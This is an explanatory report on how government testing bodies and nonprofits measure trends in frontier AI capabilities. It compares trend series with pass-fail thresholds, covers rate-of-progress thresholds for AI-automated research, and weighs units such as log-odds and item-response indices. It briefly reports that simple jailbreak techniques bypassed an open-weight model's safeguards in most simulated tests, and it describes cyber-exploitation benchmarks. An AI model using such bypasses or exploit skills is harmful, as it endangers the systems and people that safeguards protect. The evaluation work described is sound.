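# How governments track trends in frontier AI capabilities

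## Who tracks AI capabilities for governments, and what they measure

Tracking trends in frontier AI capabilities means testing successive generations of AI models in comparable ways and using the results to estimate how fast the models are improving. A small number of bodies do this for governments. The UK and the US each run a testing unit inside a government department. Two nonprofits, METR and Epoch AI, publish much of the data that other people cite. An international group of scientists and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, each summarise the evidence. Nearly all of this work has appeared since 2023. Its readers are ministers and legislators, most of whom have never tested a model.

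### Models, agents and how a test works

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. The set of frontier models changes every few months, so anyone tracking the frontier has to keep testing new models.

A model by itself takes in text or images and returns text. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes agents as "AI that can do things for you". The software that turns a model into an agent is called a scaffold. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model, and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the model finishes or runs out of budget.

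A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so that different models' scores can be compared. In a common type of cybersecurity task, called capture the flag, testers set up a few computers cut off from the internet and leave a security hole in one of them. The hole gives access to a file containing a random string of characters, the flag. The testers give the agent a command line and tell it to find the flag. The agent scans the machines, tries something, reads the error message and tries something else. It passes if it submits the right string before its budget runs out; otherwise it fails, regardless of how good the attempt was. Since the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, the testers run it several times. A model that finds the flag in six of ten runs has a 60% success rate on that task, and its benchmark score is its average success rate across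 all the tasks. Testers may also time skilled people on the same task to express its difficulty in hours.

Many tests in biology and chemistry have no flag to find, so testers grade written answers against a rubric that specialists wrote, often using a second model to do the grading.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the best a model can do through prompts, scaffolds and computing budget. A model with a clumsy scaffold and a small budget can fail tasks that it would pass with a better scaffold and a larger budget. The AI Security Institute worked on this early, and reported in May 2024 that its in-house agents ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Testers get better at elicitation over time, so some of the rise in scores from one year to the next may come from better testing rather than better models. Safeguards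 can also distort scores, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same as inability on a test of dangerous skills.

Governments also want to know how many months open-weight models lag behind closed models in reaching the same level of capability. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the models. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. The lag matters to governments because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to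 ten months.

GLM-5.3, the next model in that line, shows why the number worries people. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. But the US government's testers had ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in their own assessment twelve days earlier.

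### The Bletchley summit

In June 2023 the UK's science department employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute. The government recruited a taskforce over the summer, and in November it hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration there and agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

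The UK's new AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce that same month, and the agreement on evaluations gave it models to test. The institute says it began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24. In April 2024 it ran a first baseline exercise on publicly available models, covering cyber skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

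The literature review became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired it. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part in the interim edition of May 2024. Because the UK institute supplied the secretariat, agreement between the report and the institute's findings is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

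### The British institute and the American centre

The AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and ultimately answers to a minister. It has more than 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access to top models". *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that it has tested more than 30 models. The review also lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data, and government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit those companies to work with the institute. Beaumont says developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous and reproducible. Relying on voluntary cooperation is a weakness, however, because a developer that withdrew could leave a gap in the institute's record.

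The institute chooses what to measure based on the threats that concern its department. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, combines results from two years of such tests for the public. The institute shares other results privately, through briefings and crisis exercises with national security partners and across government.

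The American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because an executive order told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The State Department made the same change in wording in October, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’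 wording across all official communications* (2026). Anything the centre published before autumn 2026 carries an older name.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre is to be industry's main contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre must also assess "adversary" systems, their adoption and the state of international competition. So the US government wants it, in part, to measure the gap between American and Chinese models, and its published 2026 assessments include three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

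The centre has good access to frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The announcement also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the centre's renegotiated agreements. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which keeps refusals from interfering with the tests. But NIST's news list includes reports on only a handful of models, so officials have seen much more of what frontier models can do than the public has.

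The US centre's weak points are its funding and its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The gap will probably widen, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. The centre had no permanent head in November 2026, and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director. The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to the president's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Critics fear that the White House could soften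 or bury findings. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The centre and NIST still publish assessments of Chinese models and guidance on methods, but recent public results on the strongest American models are much harder to find. The centre published its GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September. NIST has since issued guidance under the centre's new name, including a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August, but the first claim is too strong for the autumn as a whole.

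Bodies of this kind also meet in a network, which the US first convened in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change Beaumont presents as a commitment to evidence-driven approaches. The network has no model access of its own and depends on what its members contribute. It supports trend-tracking mainly through its work on methods. Members publish shared measurement practices and run joint tests, such as a 2025 exercise on agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Joint tests are also a natural way to find out why two countries score the same model differently.

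### Nonprofits, scientists and the OECD

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a donor-funded nonprofit in California. It does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits, and in some cases a model before release. It answers to its own board and has no official duty to any government. Its best-known product is a series of time horizons, which estimate the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it added models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to the series in the winter of 2025–26. It also needed much longer tasks, because most of the original ones had taken people eight hours or less.

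Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, collects public data on models, chips and data centres, runs benchmarks on publicly available models, and combines many test results into one capability index. Philanthropic grants pay for most of this, and commissioned work pays for some. OpenAI, for instance, paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which drew criticism when the funding became public. Neither Epoch AI nor METR reports to a minister, but governments use their data because it is public and goes back years.

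The International AI Safety Report reviews what the testers, developers and other researchers have published and assesses how far it can be trusted. Its writers are mainly academics, who do no testing of their own and have no privileged access to models. The UK pays for the secretariat, and the participating governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers control the text.

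The OECD gets most of its budget from its member governments, reports to them, and works from published evidence. In 2025 it published indicators that rate AI on five-level scales for human abilities such as language, problem solving and vision. An education or labour ministry may find these more useful than a score for cyber capabilities, but five levels are too coarse to show much change within a year.

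### The readers

The developer, rather than the people who receive this information, usually decides whether a particular model goes on sale. Ministers and legislators approve funding, write laws and choose when to act, and their staff have to turn charts into short written advice. The Treasury's £120 million was one such decision. Another came in June 2026, when the US House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

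Government testers sometimes report directly to decision-makers. On 29 November 2026, the British institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter was published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and that same day Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that capabilities were "advancing rapidly", that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". They also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

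Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. That agreement will have to deal with newer models than the ones the institute had tested when it wrote to him.

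## When a trend is needed and when a pass-fail test is

An agreement reached in 2027 would apply to models that nobody has built yet, so the officials drafting it need some idea of how capable those models will be. For that they need a trend series, meaning measurements of successive models on the same or linked tests, from which testers estimate how fast a capability is changing. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model, and with what safeguards, needs a pass-fail test, which compares that model with a fixed threshold. Testers can often use the same tasks for both, but they have to design the testing differently.

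| | Trend series | Pass-fail test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How fast is the capability changing? | Is this model above the line? |
| Unit of analysis | A succession of models | One model |
| Where precision matters | Across the whole range | Near the line |
| What must stay constant | Tasks, scoring and testing effort, from one model to the next | The line and what it stands for |
| Who acts on the answer | Ministers, legislators, funders | Whoever decides on release and safeguards |
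| Cost of an error | Laws and budgets come too early or too late | A dangerous model goes out, or a harmless one waits |

OpenAI's safety procedure is a typical pass-fail design. According to the company's 2025 revision, staff report on whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal advisory group reviews that report and another on safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. According to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards.

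The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures a trend. The institute plotted the best result so far at each date and did not aim to compare particular models or developers.

### Precision, constancy and error

Suppose a team can build 60 tasks, and the pass-fail threshold is set at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. For a pass-fail test, nearly all 60 tasks should take about eight hours. The team will learn little about weaker models, since a model that can manage one-hour tasks and one that can manage two-hour tasks will both fail almost everything, but a pass-fail test does not need to tell them apart. To measure a trend, the team has to spread the tasks from a few minutes to several days, which leaves only a handful near any particular threshold.

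Even a pass-fail test can be imprecise at its threshold. In 2024 Anthropic's threshold for autonomous capability in Claude 3 was succeeding at least 10% of the time on at least half the tasks. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, objected that such a threshold is hard to translate into an amount of risk to society. Chance can also distort the result. If testers stop after ten attempts, a model whose true success rate on a task is exactly 10% will fail all ten, and so be wrongly failed on that task, about 35% of the time.

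Some errors affect a pass-fail test but not a trend. If the tasks are easier than the testers think, every model's time horizon might come out twice as long as it should. The testers would still find the right doubling time, because the error is the same for every model. But if they were running a pass-fail test with a threshold of eight hours, they would wrongly put every model with a true horizon between four and eight hours above it. Anyone running a pass-fail test should also use the best scaffold available, but a better scaffold can distort a trend, so anyone extending one has to retest some older models with the new scaffold to keep the series comparable.

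Errors in a pass-fail test can also last longer than errors in a trend. Testers can correct a trend when the next model arrives. But if a test wrongly places a model below the threshold and the developer releases it, the developer can withdraw the model only if it has kept the weights private.

### A line at eight hours

Suppose three models, released at months 0, 6 and 12, have 50% time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the pass-fail threshold is 8 hours. This is not far from real practice, since Anthropic's (2026) history of its safety policy mentions a 2024 benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

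A pass-fail test gives the result "below the threshold" all three times, so someone who saw only those results could not tell this developer from one whose models had stayed at one hour all year.

The measured horizons contain more information. They double every six months, and 8 hours is one doubling beyond 4, so if the trend continues the crossing comes near month 18. In general:

months until crossing = doubling time × log₂(line ÷ current horizon)

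At month 12 that is 6 × log₂(8 ÷ 4), or six months.

If the testers have overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the true figures are 0.5, 1 and 2 hours. The doubling time is still six months, but the newest model is two doublings from the line, so the crossing moves to month 24. If they have underestimated by the same factor, the true figures are 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the newest model is already at the line. A twofold error in the measured level therefore moves the crossing date by one doubling time, six months in either direction. With the underestimate, the pass-fail result for the newest model was also wrong, and its developer may have released it without the safeguards it needed.

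A minister may be able to tolerate an error of six months, since a bill can easily take longer than that to pass, but a developer deciding on a release this week cannot.

The level error shifts the crossing date by six months however distant the line is, but an error in the doubling time shifts it more for more distant lines. If the true doubling time from month 12 onwards is eight months instead of six, the crossing at 8 hours moves only from month 18 to month 20. A line at 64 hours is four doublings away, so its crossing moves from month 36 to month 44.

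An error in a single model can be worse still when there are only three, which is too few for a trend that anyone should act on. If the third model's horizon is really 2 hours and the other two figures are right, a line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons has a doubling time of twelve months and does not reach 8 hours until month 34.

### Warning and clearance

The main argument for tracking a trend is that it lets people see models approaching a threshold before they reach it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, in late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The models would have failed a test with a 50% pass mark on both dates.

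But a trend is not enough to clear a model for release. Suppose, in the example above, a developer finishes a new model at month 17. The trend implies a horizon of about 7.1 hours, just under the threshold. Individual models scatter around any trend, and if they commonly fall a factor of 1.5 above or below it, this one could have a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 11 hours, so someone has to test it. The institute warns that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", but a minister who reads that a capability doubles every eight months will probably extrapolate from it.

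A pass-fail test suits the decision because both have only two outcomes. The people responsible can also agree on the threshold before they see the result, when there is less pressure to move it. But the results don't show how close models are getting to the threshold. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High" for cybersecurity. Then, in August 2026, it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical. The ratings alone didn't show outsiders how far the earlier models had already moved from High toward Critical. Outsiders could have followed the findings OpenAI publishes with each release, but that would have meant assembling a trend series.

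A trend series might not have given more warning. Testers get a new data point only when a new model appears, and a better training method could raise the frontier from 4 hours to 10 in one release. If that happened at month 13, the extrapolated date would be five months too late. Testers who ran a pass-fail test on the new model would find out at once.

Anthropic's early safety policy tried to make a pass-fail test give early warning by adding a buffer. It aimed to set the threshold low enough that a model could grow sixfold in scale before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Choosing the size of a buffer requires a trend, because it depends on how fast the capability rises with scale.

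Thresholds also become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. A pass-fail result also settles a decision only while somebody remains committed to acting on it. Later in February, Anthropic replaced the policy that set this threshold. The old version had what Semafor called a binary trigger: past a certain line, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new version allows more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors carried on.

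Pass-fail results go out of date, too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The same approach would suit a test result that places a model below a capability threshold.

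### Lines drawn on the rate of progress

For one kind of risk, companies have combined a trend with a pass-fail test by using a rate of progress as the threshold. They worry that AI will speed up AI research, so that each generation of models helps to produce the next one sooner. A test of one model may miss this, because the effect shows up in how quickly successive models improve.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in either of two ways. The first is a pass-fail condition, met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires AI progress to run at double its baseline pace, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. If better hardware and algorithms together gave a ninefold gain in a baseline year, doubling the pace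 would give an 81-fold gain, since gains multiply. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the wording of two other companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies a fivefold speedup, meaning a generational improvement, such as from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind gives no number and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so its fivefold figure may not last.

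Anterola and colleagues wanted a single threshold that fitted all three companies' wording and that an outsider could check. They propose that a model crosses it by causing AI progress to run at at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They chose three months to match the extra progress in Anthropic's threshold, which is a year at double speed. If baseline progress is r per year, a year at double speed adds an extra r. Progress at five times the baseline adds an extra 4r per year, so three months of it also adds r.

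The two lines match only in that total. A company running at three times the baseline for a whole year would make 2r of extra progress, twice what Anthropic's line requires, but would never cross the fivefold line. Anterola and colleagues call their proposal a floor, and any company could adopt a stricter line.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

To apply such a line, someone has to measure progress, estimate a baseline and decide what counts as a break from it. Anterola and colleagues prefer to measure progress with Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate the baseline by fitting a trend to the scores from a set period. They insist that this period stay fixed, because otherwise continuous acceleration raises the baseline along with the current rate, and a break may never appear.

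Suppose the best model gains 10 points on an index in one year, and the yearly gain then grows by 50% each year.

| Year | Points gained | Multiple of year 0 | Multiple of the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Suppose the rate of progress grows by 50% each year. Measured against a fixed baseline of year 0, it passes a twofold threshold in year 2 and a fivefold threshold in year 4. If the baseline is instead the previous year, the multiple stays at 1.5, even after decades. A rolling baseline can therefore reveal a sudden jump, but not steady acceleration, however much of it accumulates.

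The choice of baseline period also matters. Anthropic's February 2026 wording referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI's refers to 2024 alone. A longer period gives a more precise estimate. But if progress had already sped up by 2024, a baseline from that year is steeper and the threshold is harder to cross. A company that could choose its period after seeing the results could probably choose whether it had crossed the threshold.

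Anthropic has since dropped the calendar dates. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. This makes sense for isolating the effect of AI, but nobody can observe what progress would have been without AI, and Anthropic makes the estimate itself. If the company hires more people and expects faster progress as a result, its baseline can rise too, which brings back part of the problem with a rolling baseline.

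Anterola and colleagues tried their own rule on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model of April 2026, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, was only two months older, so they used Opus 4.5 to meet the three-month condition. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos, so the gain was 16 points, or 43.6 points a year. For the baseline they used the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of five.

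They warn that the scores, which they extracted from a PDF, are imprecise. An error of one point in each score could put the ratio anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. That whole range is below a threshold of five, but it includes values on both sides of a threshold of three. The ratio also does not show why progress sped up. More computing power could have the same effect as automated research, so they suggest checking for it, although they add that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause.

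### Acting too late, or on a forecast

A threshold on the observed rate of progress tends to trigger late, because a new model can help with research only after it is built, and its contribution therefore appears only in its successors. A developer could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the dates when models become available inside the company.

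*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's line triggers too late. The line triggers only after six months of progress at five times the old pace, which equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, a figure the post rounds to three. The post also expresses doubt that anyone could measure the acceleration well enough, since Epoch AI's estimate for one of the best-studied trends, the efficiency of training algorithms, has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

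The same post proposes a fixed threshold as an alternative, under which developers should halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. An independent body would decide whether a model has crossed it. The post estimates that this leaves roughly two years to prepare, assuming horizons double every 3.5 months. That date is imprecise because two months could mean about 330 hours of working time or about 1,460 hours of calendar time. By the formula from the earlier example, this choice alone moves the crossing by more than seven months at that doubling time. Still, an outside body could apply a fixed threshold without estimating how fast progress would have been without AI help.

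Anthropic's policy avoids the delay by letting the company act on a doubling it observes or expects. It did so on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on what its current models had done. One day earlier, in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about a succession of models.

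Days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic's determination rests on forecasts that outsiders cannot check. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

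At this threshold Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, pursue ambitious security research, and assess its models' behaviour more systematically. These plans concern how the company works, not whether to release a particular model. Anthropic's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate policy question, alongside safeguards for individual models, and the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

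## Choosing a unit of progress

Measuring whether AI progress has doubled its pace requires a unit of progress, but there is no agreed unit for AI capability. Testers have tried at least six: the percentage of tasks a model solves, the hardest tier of tasks it reaches, its score compared with that of human experts, its score on a capability index, the number of months it is behind the leader, and the price of completing a fixed job.

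Five things matter in a unit for tracking a trend:

- Equal steps should mean equal progress, so that a gain of ten this year and ten next year means a steady pace.
- The best models should not hit a ceiling within a year or two.
- A change should mean something to a person who has never seen the test.
- The result should not depend much on which tasks the testers happened to pick.
- Testers should be able to afford it for every important new model.

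| Unit | Equal steps? | Ceiling | Meaning outside the test | Robust to choice of tasks? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on a fixed suite | No | Early | Little | No | Low |
| Highest difficulty tier | No | At the top tier | Good | No, since the top tier may hold few tasks | Moderate |
| Score relative to experts | No | Soon after models pass the experts | Good | No, and it depends on the choice of experts too | High |
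| Capability index | Roughly, by assumption | Late, if harder tests keep joining | Almost none | Better than the others | Low with other people's scores, high without |
| Lag in months | In time, not in capability | None | Good | No | Moderate |
| Cost of a fixed result | Yes, as ratios | None | Good | Partly | Low, once a model can do the job |

An index is probably the best of these for estimating the speed of progress, but a legislator won't know what a point on it means. Months and dollars are easy to understand, but either can stay the same while capability improves sharply.

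### How percentages distort speed

The success rate on a fixed suite of tasks is the easiest unit to measure and the most common. A gain of ten percentage points does not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, though most people will assume it does.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 73% chance means odds of about 2.7. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose all the tasks in a suite are equally hard, and the best model's ability rises by one unit of log-odds per period.

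| Period | Log-odds | Odds | Score | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 |

Ability rises at the same pace throughout, but progress measured by the score seems to speed up and then slow down. In the next period the score would gain only 7 points, and a minister who saw one chart per period might conclude that AI progress had stalled. A model near the top of the scale can gain points only on the few tasks it still fails, while one near the bottom may be improving on many tasks without yet passing any of them.

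Log-odds are also a choice of scale, and there is a little evidence in their favour. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. In percentages, a gain of one point on MMLU went with a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, so the two exams would give different rates of progress for the same models. In log-odds, a gain of one unit on MMLU went with a gain of 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16). Six models are too few to establish that log-odds are the true scale, and the probit, another S-shaped scale, did about as well.

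The more obvious problem is that scores can hit a ceiling. In May 2026 CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, published scores for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored at least 96% on each of three sets of maths competition problems, and they were never more than three points apart. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek only 32%, so tracking the maths alone would have suggested that DeepSeek had caught up when it had not.

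The same thing happened in the public argument over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous in cybersecurity for a general release. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and that many of the tests were close to saturation, meaning that leading models solve so much of a test that it no longer separates them. Newer tests were less saturated. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57% and GPT-5.5 41%.

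A test can also saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, contains 898 flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the attack the test asks for, so Epoch AI counts 65% as full marks. On that scale, a raw score of 60% is nearly perfect, though a reader who saw only the raw score would think it mediocre.

### Tiers and experts

Difficulty tiers describe AI capabilities in terms people can picture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short cyber tasks in four tiers. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. A legislator who hears that AI has reached the expert tier has some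 idea of what that means, but would have none if told that it scored 57% on ExploitBench.

But when a model reaches a tier depends heavily on what counts as reaching it. The institute reports average success rates, with five attempts per task, while a headline is more likely to be about the first success. Suppose a model has only a 10% chance of solving an expert task per attempt. Over 40 independent attempts, five at each of eight tasks, the chance of at least one success is 98.5%. Even with a 2% chance per attempt, it is 55%. The first success can therefore come long before the model is reliable, and it comes sooner if the testers run more attempts.

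Tiers are also too coarse to show how fast models are improving. A series with four tiers can record at most three moves to a higher tier, and it shows no progress between them. Once models reach the top tier, the series cannot show further improvement, because a model that resembles a ten-year veteran is rated the same as one that no human could match.

Counting the steps completed in one long task gives a finer scale. The institute does this with "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. However, the steps vary in difficulty. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so the next step was evidently harder for GLM-5.2 than several of the earlier ones. The testers could not tell from this whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

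Testers can score a model against an expert baseline by giving specialists the same tasks and comparing the results, as AISI does for chemistry and biology in its trends report. This unit is expensive because the specialists have to be paid. It also has a ceiling, which depends on how well the specialists do. If they score 60%, a perfect model scores 1.67 times as high. If they score 90%, a perfect model scores only 1.11 times as high, so a model described as "slightly better than experts" may have made no mistakes.

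The date when models overtake experts also depends on whom the testers recruit. If ability rises by one unit of log-odds every six months, a model's score passes 60% about four months before it passes 75%. Testers whose specialists score 75% will therefore announce the crossing about four months later than testers of the same models whose specialists score 60%. Costa wants anyone using a human baseline to report who took part and how expert they were, and to give people and models matching tools and time. That makes the comparison fairer, but crossing the baseline still reveals little about the pace of progress, which may be the same before and after even though the news coverage changes.

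### The item-response model

Exam boards have faced a version of this problem for decades, since students sit different papers of different difficulty and the board still has to compare them. Their solution is an item-response model, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, with AI models as the students:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

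θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty, both in log-odds. The model succeeds half the time when the two are equal, and 73% of the time when ability is one unit above difficulty. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the observed successes and failures.

A major advantage of this formula is that it can compare models that took different tests. Suppose model B scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, so the hard test is about two units harder. An older model, A, took only the easy test and scored 50%, which puts it two units below B. A newer model, C, took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above B and therefore three units above A. The formula also predicts that C would score 95% on the easy test and A would score 12% on the hard one, which testers can check.

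When a test becomes too easy for models, its old results can still be part of a long series, as long as enough models have taken both that test and its successor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the nonprofit Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also uses the scale to make forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently, but Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the scale, funded the paper, and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it.

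Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks where the simple model has single tasks, and gives each one a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

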